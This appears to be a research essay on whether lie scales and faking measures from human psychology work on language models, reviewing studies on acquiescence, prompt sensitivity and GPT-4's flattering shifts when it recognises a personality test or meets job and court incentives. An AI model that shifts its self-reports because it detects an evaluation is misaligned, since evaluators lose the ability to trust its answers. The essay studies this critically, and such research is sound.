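A model that always agrees scores 6 points on the Eysenck scale, which looks like an ordinary person's score, so the scale is poor at exposing such a model. On the MMPI-2, the same model gets the lowest possible score and appears completely candid.

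These formulas can be applied to the PsychoBench scores. A model that answered at random would match Llama 2 7B's average of 13.7 by saying "yes" to 14% of the items, and GPT-3.5's 9.6 by saying "yes" to 60%. Neither score is evidence of favourable self-presentation until random answering has been ruled out. GPT-4 (18.0) and text-davinci-003 (17.8) averaged more than 15, which is the highest average that a fixed leaning towards "yes" or "no" could produce.

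### GPT-3.5 on three lie measures

In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Ann Speed of Sandia National Laboratories gave GPT-3.5 a set of psychological tests on 1, 2 and 9 June and 10 July 2023, and the MMPI-2 once, on 12 June. Because the model kept replying that it was an AI without feelings or opinions, she began by asking it to "pretend you are not an AI model". When she asked what it was doing, it replied a couple of times that it had created a persona based on positive human traits. A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but if this one was accurate, the role itself called for flattering answers, which could have made the results misleading.

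GPT-3.5 scored above the average for men on impression management and below it on self-deception on Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. Agreeing raises the score on about half of the inventory's items and disagreeing raises it on the rest, so the effect of a habit of agreeing would largely cancel out. Samson, a chatbot built on a version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards, scored 0 on impression management, though Speed tested it only once.

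The second measure was the lie scale of the Coopersmith Self-Esteem Inventory, which has eight items and gives a point for each answer of "like me". People who score three or more must retake the test and try to be more honest with themselves. GPT-3.5 reached that threshold in two of its four ordinary sittings, scoring 4 on 9 June and 3 on 10 July. The two measures did not rise and fall together. The lie score was highest on 9 June, when impression management was not particularly high, and impression management peaked on 10 July.

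The MMPI-2 reports its results as T-scores, which put every scale on a common footing:

T = 50 + 10 × (score − mean of the norm group) / standard deviation of the norm group.

A T-score of 50 is average, and each 10 points is one standard deviation. About 68% of people score between 40 and 60. GPT-4's lie score in PsychoBench would be T = 75 compared with the men in the norm group.

| MMPI-2 scale | What it is meant to detect | GPT-3.5's T-score |
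|---|---|---|
| L | Denial of ordinary weaknesses | 35 (lowest possible) |
| K | Subtler defensiveness | 30 (lowest possible) |
| F | Answers unlike the general population's | 98 |
| VRIN | Inconsistent, random-looking answers | 61 |
| TRIN | Answering "true" regardless of content | 120 |

GPT-3.5 scored low on the L scale largely because it answered "true" to 77% of the questions, and "true" never earns a point on that scale. Taken alone, the low score would suggest someone who admits to everything. But its score on TRIN, which compares answers to contradictory statements, was seven standard deviations above average, and a TRIN score above 80 invalidates the whole profile.

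A general tendency to answer "true" may not fully explain GPT-3.5's score of zero on the L scale. A respondent who said "true" to 77% of items regardless of content would score about 3.5 on average, with only a 2% chance (0.77 to the power of 15) of scoring zero. So GPT-3.5 probably agreed with the admissions of weakness more readily than with other statements, but one sitting isn't enough to tell how much of the score was due to content.

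A tendency to agree could also explain why the two lie scales seem to contradict each other. Agreeing with items raises the score on the Coopersmith scale and lowers it on the MMPI-2, so the same tendency could make GPT-3.5's answers look suspicious on the first and frank on the second.

Speed acknowledged that the TRIN score made the results questionable, but interpreted the clinical scales anyway and concluded that the profile, if valid, showed severe psychopathology. Her reason was that the normal VRIN score showed the model had not answered at random. But a normal VRIN score does not make the profile valid, because someone who always answers "true" is not answering at random either, and their answers are still uninformative.

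The sitting was also interrupted at item 489, about alcohol and drugs, when GPT-3.5 stopped pretending. Speed had to skip the item and finish in a new chat. When she tried to repeat the test on 28 July, the model refused to go on pretending, citing ethical considerations, and she gave up at item 190. Because GPT-3.5 behaved differently in July than it had in June, a score should be reported with its date and the exact model version.

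### Consistency checks on a larger group of models

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used the MMPI-2's own checks to decide which models to trust. For each of 100 characters, they gave every model a description a few sentences long and had it mark each test statement, presented separately, as true or false of that character. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, which triggered TRIN, and the researchers excluded it. Results were also untrustworthy for models with a VRIN score above 80, the usual limit for people, because items on the same scale no longer varied together as they should.

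The study does not discuss the lie scale in detail, but it publishes L scores for about two dozen models, ranging from 38 to 67. Falcon-7B Instruct has one of the two lowest scores, as expected, because a respondent who answers "true" 96% of the time should earn only about 0.6 of the 15 points. Llama 2 7B Chat has the highest. The list includes nine pairs of a pretrained model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, and the instruction-trained version scored higher in six of them. Training might make models deny more faults, or it might only make them agree less often with whatever they read. The L scale cannot separate these explanations because every item gives the point for answering "false".

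These scores also cannot show whether models deny more faults than people do. Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated their T-scores from the answers of 41 language models, because the averages for models and people differed too much. A T-score of 67 therefore means 1.7 standard deviations above the average model in the study.

### Agreement with opposite statements

Questionnaires with items keyed in both directions allow a direct test for a tendency to agree. Sühr and colleagues used 50 personality statements, some describing a trait, such as being outgoing, and others describing its opposite, such as being withdrawn. They reversed the scores on the opposite statements, then subtracted the average of those reversed scores from the average for the rest. Someone who answers consistently gets a difference near zero, and a program that always strongly agrees gets 4, the maximum.

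In a sample of more than a million people, the average score was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B scored about 1.5, which was significantly outside the human range. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but not statistically outside the human range.

Huang and colleagues object that the paired statements are not strict negations of each other, so it can be reasonable to agree with both. That is true of some pairs, but people answered the same statements and did not show the same leaning on average.

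Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) report the largest and most recent test of this kind in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and compared them with 20,993 people. They treated each answer as the sum of a trait, a bias towards one end of the scale and random noise. If traits drive the answers, respondents who agree more with statements describing a trait should agree less with statements describing its opposite. The correlation between the two sets of answers was negative in people (−0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait) but positive in models (0.61 to 0.81).

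The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias follows from the correlation *r*:

share due to bias = (1 + *r*) / 2.

This gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Five models gave the same number for every item. The bias was smaller in proprietary models than in open ones, but still larger than in the average person. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score would not correct for the bias.

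Meyer and colleagues also found that a questionnaire's apparent reliability in models depended almost entirely on how its items were keyed. When nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally suggest a well-defined trait. When the key was balanced, agreement between items fell to about zero. Vasiliuk and colleagues took alphas of around 0.8 as evidence that the MMPI-2 works for models, but on a scale like L, a habit of answering "true" or "false" could produce such a value by itself.

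High lie scores may still be more than an artefact. The 81% to 90% figure covers only differences between models, so it would not reflect a tendency to deny faults that all models shared equally. Meyer and colleagues also point out that their analysis counts socially desirable responding as trait, because it pushes answers to opposite statements in opposite directions. Their result mainly undermines rankings of models by scores from unbalanced scales.

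The same method works on the Eysenck lie scale if the researcher keeps the two kinds of item apart. Write *v* for the share of the six virtues a model claims and *f* for the share of the fifteen faults it denies. Then

favourable self-description = (*v* + *f*) / 2

leaning towards "yes" = (*v* − *f*) / 2.

| Answers | *v* | *f* | Total score | Favourable self-description | Leaning towards "yes" |
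|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Claims 3 virtues, denies 15 faults | 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Claims 6 virtues, denies 12 faults | 1 | 0.8 | 18 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Claims and denies everything | 1 | 1 | 21 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two patterns in the middle of the table both total 18, GPT-4's average in PsychoBench, but only one leans clearly towards "no". The published totals cannot show which pattern is closer to GPT-4's actual answers.

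The calculation assumes that virtue and fault items measure the same thing, but the Barcelona students' answers give reason to doubt this. It also cannot distinguish a model that says "no" to everything from one that truthfully denies having done things only people do. A few control questions can help separate the two, because a model that says "no" to everything will also say "no" when asked whether Paris is in France. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) used another control, a template with no content where the item would be, to see which answer option a model prefers when there is nothing to answer.

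### Stability across prompts

Researchers disagree about whether a model's scores stay the same when the prompt is reworded. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) took three prompts with the same meaning from three earlier studies, including PsychoBench, and used each prompt to give ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same 300 personality items. ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 out of 5 with one prompt, 3.22 with another and 2.47 with the third. They then reversed the order of the answer options or the direction of the scale. Of the 30 statistical comparisons between prompts for each model, 29 showed a significant difference for ChatGPT and between 19 and 26 did for the Llama models. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM would not answer the questionnaire.

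Huang and colleagues varied far more features of the test at once and reached the opposite conclusion, that GPT-3.5's scores are fairly stable. They combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two option orders to make 2,500 versions of the test. The standard deviations of GPT-3.5's scores across these versions were 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 across people. Only about 3% of the versions gave results far from the rest. The average scores also stayed stable from September 2023 to January 2024, even though the model version changed once.

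But GPT-3.5 was the most favourable case. GPT-4 Turbo's standard deviations across the same versions were between 0.72 and 0.87, so changing the prompt could move its score about as much as scores differ among people. Huang and colleagues still call its answers satisfactorily consistent, because they cluster in one region of the possible scores instead of spreading evenly. This clustering rules out random answering, but it is a low standard for a measurement.

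The two studies are largely compatible. An average over thousands of prompts can be stable even when any single prompt gives a misleading result, and most published lie scores come from a single prompt. Neither study included a lie scale, so it is unknown how much lie scores vary between prompts. A researcher can estimate this by using several prompts and reporting the spread.

### The meaning of the same score in a person and a model

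Huang and colleagues concede that stable answers do not show that a test measures what it is supposed to. Comparing a model with a human norm requires measurement invariance: two respondents with the same amount of a trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(*x* | *w*, *g*) = F(*x* | *w*),

where F is the distribution of the answers *x*, *w* is the amount of the trait and *g* is the group. Once the trait is known, the group should add no information.

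Psychologists check whether a test measures the same thing in two populations by seeing whether its items group together in the same way in both. Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers fall into five groups that match the five traits. None of the models reproduced this pattern, although GPT-4 came closest. Cronbach's alpha was still between 0.70 and 0.94, so a researcher who looked only at alpha would have missed the problem. The missing pattern is stronger evidence than the models' poor statistical fit, because the fit for the human data was also below the usual standard.

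In a later paper, *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. They recommend that researchers stop using human tests on AI systems and develop new tests instead. They also observe that giving the same answer to every item on a balanced questionnaire produces mid-range scores, which are easily mistaken for a human-like personality.

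Lie items violate measurement invariance between people and chatbots. If a person and a chatbot are equally inclined to flatter themselves, the chatbot is still more likely to deny having been late for work, because it has never had a job. Asking the model to answer as a human character removes this difference, but then the model's idea of a typical person affects the score.

### Checks before interpreting a score

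A lie score is ready to interpret only if it passes these checks:

1. The study names the items, the key, the norm, the exact model version and the role in which the model answered.
2. Refusals and "does not apply" answers appear separately and do not count as admissions or denials.
3. The score differs clearly from what the model would get by always saying "yes", always saying "no" or tossing a coin.
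4. The model claims virtues as well as denying faults, and answers control questions correctly in both directions.
5. The result holds for several wordings and option orders, and with items presented both together and separately.
6. The score stays high without the items that only a being with a human life could fail.
7. Any consistency scales in the questionnaire, such as TRIN and VRIN, are within their limits.

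## Comparing a model's answers with human faking

A lie score that passes these checks still needs an explanation, and in people, psychologists usually suspect faking. They have measured how far people shift their answers when trying to look good, so we can compare a model's shifts with human ones. Models resemble people who fake in that their answers change with the setting. But it is much harder to show that a model gains anything it wants from the change, or that it has a more honest answer it didn't give.

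### How far people shift their answers

In an instructed-faking experiment, volunteers usually answer the same questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if they were trying to get a job. The effect size (d) is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. Viswesvaran and Ones pooled many such experiments in 1999, and *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) quotes their results for the experiments that tested the same people twice. Real applicants seem to shift their answers less than these volunteers do. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants.

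| Trait | Instructed faking (d) | Applicants compared with non-applicants (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.19 |

The applicants' figure for agreeableness comes from Huber and colleagues, whose other figures for the same analysis are slightly higher than those shown here.

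The instructed-faking effects average 0.72, enough to move someone from the average to above 76% of people. *Personality and Social Desirability in Organizational Settings* (Salgado, 2005) reports a slightly smaller difference, about 0.6, for experiments in which one group fakes and a different group answers honestly.

A newer meta-analysis, *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023), found a similar effect. It used only studies that measured the same traits in two formats. When people rated each statement separately, faking raised their scores by 0.75 on average, and by 0.99 for traits that were especially desirable in the situation. When they compared statements with one another, in the forced-choice format, the increases were 0.41 and 0.61.

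Birkeland and colleagues also found that the order of the traits changed substantially for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the qualities the job seems to need. A modest average can hide large differences between applicants. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (2024) cites an estimate by König and colleagues that 32% of American applicants exaggerate their good qualities. König's team used a survey method that randomly masks each person's answer, so people can admit to exaggerating without anyone knowing they did. If those 32% were the only applicants who raised their conscientiousness scores, they would have to raise them by 1.4 standard deviations on average to produce the overall difference of 0.45. The real increase could be smaller, because applicants may differ from other people for reasons unrelated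 to faking, such as how seriously they take the test.

Huber and colleagues compared an explicit instruction to fake with a mild temptation to do so. They recruited American workers online and kept the 652 who passed attention checks. Some were told to answer once honestly and once as an ideal job candidate, in either order. Others read that people with the traits employers want would qualify for a second part of the study, with a chance of a $10 bonus, but that false answers could disqualify them. On ordinary rating scales, the explicit instruction raised scores by 0.81 and the temptation by only 0.13. The large effects in the literature therefore mainly show how much people can fake when a researcher asks them to.

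Faking changes scores on lie scales as well as personality scales. Loo and Wudel (1979), in *Estimates of fakeability on the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire*, tested female undergraduates under honest, fake-good and fake-bad instructions. They judged the questionnaire moderately fakeable, at least when the students were trying to look good, and suggested discarding respondents based on a lie-scale cutoff. Faking bad lowers lie scores instead of raising them. In another study, 180 students who pretended to have schizophrenia or to be psychopaths scored very low on the lie scale of a short EPQ-R. GPT-3.5's scores of 2.5 as a liar and 1.5 as a psychopath are therefore in the direction one would expect from a person playing those parts.

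In the 1985 norm, the average man's lie score is 7.1. If faking raised it by 0.72 standard deviations, the typical shift on a personality scale, it would reach roughly 10.2. A shift of 0.99 would take it to about 11.4. GPT-4's score of 18.0 is far above both. Faking may well raise lie scores more than personality scores, because the average man scores nearly 14 points below the maximum of 21 and a determined faker can gain most of those points. But faking is a change in score, and GPT-4's score was measured in only one setting. We would need its score in a second setting to know whether it had shifted.

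### What faking requires

Psychologists use "faking" more narrowly than "socially desirable responding". *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* (Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm, 2021) defines it as intentionally distorting answers to reach a goal, such as a job or a diagnosis, by giving deceptive answers in place of true ones. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021), researchers agree that faking is a behaviour and not a personality trait, that it presents a distorted image of the person, that it requires a desire for a specific objective, and that both the person and the situation affect whether it happens.

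Tett and Simonet put part of this into a formula, which *The "g" in Faking* (2018) uses to explain why some people fake better than others:

faking performance = opportunity × motivation × ability.

Because the terms multiply, there is no faking if any one of them is zero. Questionnaires give people plenty of opportunity to fake, since nobody can check the answers on the spot. Ability includes working out which items can make a good impression and which answers look best, so an applicant who doesn't know what the employer values will fake badly however much he wants the job.

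These accounts can be reduced to three conditions for faking. The respondent has a goal that a better impression would serve, knows which answers look good, and gives answers that differ from the honest ones. Suppose a tidy man wants a job in an archive and knows that tidiness looks good. If he says he is tidy, he isn't faking, because his answer is true. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, also distinguishes faking from self-deceptive enhancement, careless answering, and habits such as always agreeing.

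The third condition is the hardest to establish, and instructed-faking experiments address it by also asking people for honest answers. Huber and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.32 between people's honest and faked scores on the same rating scales, so one set accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the other (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Consistency doesn't show whether answers are honest. Farley and Goh found in 1976 that the Eysencks' scales were generally at least as reliable when people faked as when they answered normally.

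### GPT-4 with one question and with twenty

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports a large shift in chatbots' scores, even though nobody told them to fake. The researchers used 100 statements that measure the Big Five traits on a five-point scale, and varied how many statements went into each prompt. Each batch started a new conversation, so the model could not see its answers to earlier batches. The table shows GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials.

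| Trait | One question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people prefer. Salecha and colleagues put the rise in the four desirable traits at about 0.75 points, or 1.22 human standard deviations, though the figures for the individual traits average slightly more, at 0.81 points.

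All five changes are larger than those of people in instructed-faking experiments. People raise emotional stability most and agreeableness least, whereas GPT-4's agreeableness changed more than its emotional stability. People in these experiments are often imagining a job, but Salecha and colleagues' prompts didn't mention one. GPT-4's answers moved towards those of a generally likeable person instead.

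In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, called the effect size "insane" and said it never occurs in humans. Whether that is true depends on the comparison. People explicitly told to fake shift by about 1.0 on some traits, not far below GPT-4's average of 1.20. But GPT-4 was not told to fake, and when Huber and colleagues merely tempted people to fake, they shifted by 0.13. In the same interview, Aadesh Salecha compared the effect to meeting an average person who is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion after five questions. Even with 20 questions, though, the rise in extraversion was 0.89, which would take an average person only to about the 81st percentile. The description fits conscientiousness and openness better.

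The scores don't justify treating GPT-4's one-question answers as honest and its 20-question answers as faked. Four of the five one-question scores are within about a third of a point of 3, the middle of the scale, where answers given without regard to content also tend to average out. When the batches grew, GPT-4 may have stopped giving noncommittal answers and begun to describe a definite character. That character is flattering, so this is still socially desirable responding, but the change doesn't show that the model replaced a truer description with a falser one.

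The effect persisted through several changes to the test. Salecha and colleagues reworded the statements by hand, in case GPT-4 was repeating memorised answers, and found similar shifts. The shifts also changed little when they shuffled the items in different ways and raised the temperature from 0 to 1.2. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for each trait, but the results of Farley and Goh, and of Meyer and colleagues on one-sided scales, are reasons not to find that very reassuring.

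Reversing the items roughly halved the shift. Salecha and colleagues wrote one version in which every statement described the trait and another in which every statement negated it. The average shift was 0.76 points (1.15 human standard deviations) in the first version and 0.37 points (0.54) in the second. A growing tendency to agree cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's scores on the negated version still moved towards the desirable end as the batches grew. Agreement alone should have moved them towards the undesirable end for most traits.

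A tendency to agree may not explain the smaller shift on negated items either. If GPT-4's shift were the sum of a pull towards desirable answers and a growing tendency to agree, the original questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds of item, should give a result between their separate results of 0.37 and 0.76. It gave about 0.81. The negations themselves may have weakened the effect, perhaps because the model handles negated statements less reliably. Salecha and colleagues note that such items also behave differently in human questionnaires.

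### Recognising a personality test

Salecha and colleagues think the shift occurs because the model detects that someone is evaluating it. To test this, they first showed models a few random questions from the questionnaire and asked where the questions came from. With five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. The next table compares these identification rates with how much each model's scores changed when the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten.

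| Model | Recognised the survey from five questions | Average shift in human SDs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | over 90% | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | over 90% | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | over 90% | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | – | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 55% | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | over 90% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | – | 0.18 |

The recognition figure is for Claude 3 as a whole, so Opus and Haiku share it. Within each family, the larger or newer model shifted more. Salecha and colleagues also say that recognition seems to go with larger shifts, but the two don't always match. GPT-3.5 recognised the survey less often than PaLM 2 but shifted more, and Claude 3 Haiku hardly shifted. More capable models might also be better at both recognising the survey and shifting their answers, without one causing the other.

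Salecha and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, in which they told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Even with a single question in the prompt, its answers moved towards the desirable end about as far as they did with five questions when it had not been told. With only one question, the prompt was short and the model had no earlier answers to stay consistent with. O'Malley could not separate recognition of a test from the effect of a longer prompt, but this experiment goes some way towards doing so, at least for one model from 2023.

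Recognising a test requires less than the phrase "aware of being evaluated" suggests. A model trained on many personality questionnaires, along with people's answers and advice about them, can learn that flattering answers tend to follow such questions. The label "Big Five personality survey" would then change its answers for the same reason that the heading "Recipe" changes what it writes next. A person who recognises a test usually also knows that somebody will read the result and what depends on it. Salecha and colleagues' prompts did not mention any consequences, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether consequences affect the model's answers.

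### Confidential and public answers

Malberg and colleagues varied the audience instead of the number of questions. Their benchmark covers 30 biases in 20 models, and its social desirability test uses 16 of the 33 statements in the Marlowe-Crowne scale, such as one about always being willing to admit a mistake. They dropped the other 17 because these described emotions, thoughts or real-world dealings that a language model doesn't have. They asked the model to rate how far a statement was true of itself, and told it either that its answer would stay confidential or that the answer would become public and anyone could trace it back to the model.

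The score runs from −1 to 1. A model gets 1 if it admits to undesirable behaviour in confidence and claims desirable behaviour in public, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the audience makes no difference. Malberg and colleagues ranked the 30 biases by the average across models, and social desirability came 23rd. GPT-4o scored 0.09, compared with 0.60 for anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) and 0.48 for framing. The roughly 1,000 tests use only 16 statements, each about 60 times, so the average is less reliable than it would be with 1,000 different statements.

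GPT-4o's low figure is compatible with the high lie scores it received from Ferreira and colleagues, because the two measure different things. This test detects only the part of socially desirable responding that depends on an audience, which most resembles impression management and was small in GPT-4o. A model that claims every virtue both in confidence and in public scores 0 on this test, as does a model that admits its faults in both settings, but the first would score close to the maximum on a lie scale.

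A promise of confidentiality works only if the respondent believes it. Malberg and colleagues' promise was a sentence in a prompt, and the model had no way of checking it. The same problem arises with people. An employee who suspects that the boss will read an "anonymous" staff survey gives the same answers as in public, so the lack of a difference would be poor evidence of the employee's honesty.

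### Job selection and court assessments

In September 2026, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, brought the human design for studying faking closest to its original form. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5 on the dark traits, so their models are more recent than most of those with published lie scores. People can change their scores on such traits when researchers ask them to answer as ideal job applicants, according to *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*

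Popa and colleagues did not ask the models to rate themselves. They used TRAIT, a test written for language models, which has about 1,000 items for each trait. An item describes an everyday situation and offers four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The score is the percentage of items on which the model picks a high-trait response. Each model answered under five descriptions of the setting:

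| Condition | What Popa and colleagues told the model | Where the advantage lies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The answers are private and nobody will judge, score or share them | Nowhere |
| Look good, job | The answers decide whether the model suits a post at a leading psychological treatment centre | Low dark traits |
| Look good, court | A court will use the answers to judge readiness for lighter custody and a return to society | Low dark traits |
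| Look bad, job | The post is a senior one that involves decisions which harm employees | High dark traits |
| Look bad, court | The answers affect whether a serious case leads to prison or to clinical treatment | High dark traits |

None of these descriptions told the model how to answer. It had to work out for itself what would pay.

In the private baseline, Machiavellianism was the highest of the three traits, narcissism was lower, and psychopathy was close to zero in most models. Giving the models a reason to look good lowered most scores. Machiavellianism and narcissism fell in most models, but they fell less in the court setting than in the job setting, and a few court scores hardly moved or rose slightly. Psychopathy fell in all seven models in the job setting, but rose in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 in the court setting. Mistral Large 3, which started with a comparatively high psychopathy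 score, dropped substantially in both settings. Most of the other models could drop only slightly, because a model that picks the callous response on 1% of items cannot drop by more than one percentage point.

Prompts that implied a reason to look bad had uneven effects. Most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism for the job that involved harming employees, but the court setting gave mixed results, and psychopathy scores often barely changed or fell. Popa and colleagues point out that these prompts are ambiguous. A model could take an assessment after a serious incident as a reason to exaggerate its disturbance or to appear well behaved. Alignment training against harmful answers might also have held the scores down.

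Popa and colleagues then gave explicit instructions to test whether the models were unable to score higher. They told the models to project a ruthless strategic profile in the job setting and to appear seriously impaired in the court setting. In the job setting, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The increases were smaller in court but still substantial, and psychopathy varied more between models. So the models could produce a dark profile, but the implied version had lacked a clear request for one.

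Popa and colleagues did not run the matching experiment with an explicit instruction to look good, so their largest effects have no direct counterpart among the human effect sizes above, nearly all of which concern faking good. Okada and colleagues have tried such an instruction in work on correcting questionnaires.

GPT-4.1's results under explicit instructions need particular caution. Most models left fewer than 3% of items unanswered, but 37.4% to 61.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered out, particularly in the court setting. Popa and colleagues suspect that safety mechanisms were the cause. Among the answers that remained, GPT-4.1 showed some of the strongest increases. If, hypothetically, 61.1% of answers were missing and 90% of the rest were high-trait, the high-trait share across all items could be anywhere from 35% to 96%, depending on the missing answers. Grok 4.3 also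 omitted 7.5% to 20.9% of its answers in the explicit court setting, and Qwen 2.5 omitted 12% on psychopathy.

The statistics measure direction separately from size. Popa and colleagues compared each item under the baseline and under the new setting, counted the items that switched from a low-trait to a high-trait response (*n*₀₁) and those that switched the other way (*n*₁₀), and turned the two counts into an index between −1 and 1. Their formula simplifies to

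*Q* = (*n*₀₁ − *n*₁₀) / (*n*₀₁ + *n*₁₀ + 1).

*Q* is calculated only from the items that change. If 5 of 1,000 items switch upwards and 30 switch downwards, *Q* is −0.69, which looks like a strong effect, although the score has fallen by only 2.5 percentage points. A shift can therefore be highly consistent but too small to matter, so readers should also look at the percentage-point change.

### How far the comparison with faking holds

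Models meet the knowledge condition for faking more clearly than the other two. In Salecha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's scores on all five traits moved in the socially desirable direction. GPT-3.5 gave a hero a high lie score and a liar a low one, and Popa and colleagues' models could usually tell which answers would suit a treatment centre. A respondent without this knowledge could not produce these patterns.

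The evidence for a goal is much weaker. Most of the models answered differently when a job was at stake, as a person who wants the job would, but a language model could do this without wanting the job. Its training text contains many examples of applicants presenting themselves well, and a prompt about a job application makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Popa and colleagues describe the models as adapting their answers to incentives, norms and social cues in the prompt, and do not interpret the results as intentional impression management.

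The prompts that implied a reason to look bad come closest to distinguishing the two explanations. A respondent who cares about the outcome should be as willing to give a dark answer as a virtuous one if both bring an advantage. The models shifted readily towards virtuous answers but only hesitantly towards dark ones, which fits a learned preference for respectable answers better than an attempt to gain an advantage. This evidence is not decisive, because the prompts were ambiguous. A human might also hesitate to tell a court psychologist that he enjoys hurting people, even if it could get him a lighter sentence.

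Experiments that instruct a person or a model to fake measure the ability to fake and give no evidence about goals. Volunteers who fake at a researcher's request are cooperating with the researcher, and a model that projects a ruthless profile on request is following instructions, as it normally does. Psychologists learn about motive from real applicants, who have something to gain and have not been asked to fake. A chatbot that reads about an imaginary job at a treatment centre has no comparable stake in its answers.

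The third condition requires an honest answer to compare with the faked one, and so far researchers have only answers from other prompts. GPT-4's replies to single questions are mostly near the midpoint. The private baseline used by Popa and colleagues is a description of a setting, like their other four, and a model can respond to the words "will not be judged" just as it responds to "selection process". People's honest answers can serve as a baseline because they are based on facts about their own lives, which a model lacks for many lie items. When an item is about something a model does do, such as admitting mistakes, researchers could compare its answer with its conduct.

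These difficulties matter most for a score that stays high. In an example with invented figures, two models take the full Eysenck lie scale, first in a private setting and then as part of a job selection.

| | Private setting | Job selection | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Model B | 8 | 17 | +2.1 |

A researcher who ran only the job selection would find the same score for both models and might call both of them fakers. Model B does resemble a faker in that its answers change with the occasion. Model A describes itself in the same flattering way on every occasion, so it is not faking in the psychological sense. Its score could reflect true denials, a fixed habit of saying "no", or a favourable character that the model presents to everyone. The last of these is closest to self-deceptive enhancement in humans, but nobody has shown that the model believes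 its answers.

A constant score is good evidence against faking only if the score could have risen and the private setting really differed from the public one. GPT-4 scored 18.0 in PsychoBench, so it could gain only three more points, or 0.7 human standard deviations, which is about the size of an ordinary instructed-faking effect. And if a model can recognise a personality survey from five questions, it may still recognise a "private" sitting with all 100 EPQ-R items in one prompt as a test. A better comparison would present the lie items one at a time and without a label in one condition, and all together, with a stated consequence, in the other. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from GPT-4's score whether it was faking.

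## Finding out why a trained assistant denies ordinary faults

A chatbot may deny an ordinary fault because the denial is true, because alignment training taught it to speak as a character with ideal manners, because it is reproducing the kind of answer it learned from text, or because it is choosing answers to influence an evaluator. Only the last is faking. More than one of these reasons can apply in the same test. For example, a model might truthfully deny ever being late for work, then claim that all its habits are good because the character it speaks as would say so.

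### Denials that are true

A denial is evidence of lying only if some of the people who deny the fault have it. In the earlier example about theft, about 66% of the denials were false. That figure came from the formula *cd* / (*cd* + 1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of respondents with the fault and *d* the share of those who deny it. No chatbot has ever pocketed a pin, so *c* is 0:

share of denials that are false = (0 × *d*) / (0 × *d* + 1 − 0) = 0.

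If a chatbot is asked 1,000 times whether it has ever stolen anything and always says no, every answer is true, even if it would conceal a real theft. Including more items like this in the score doesn't help, because the chatbot can truthfully deny them all.

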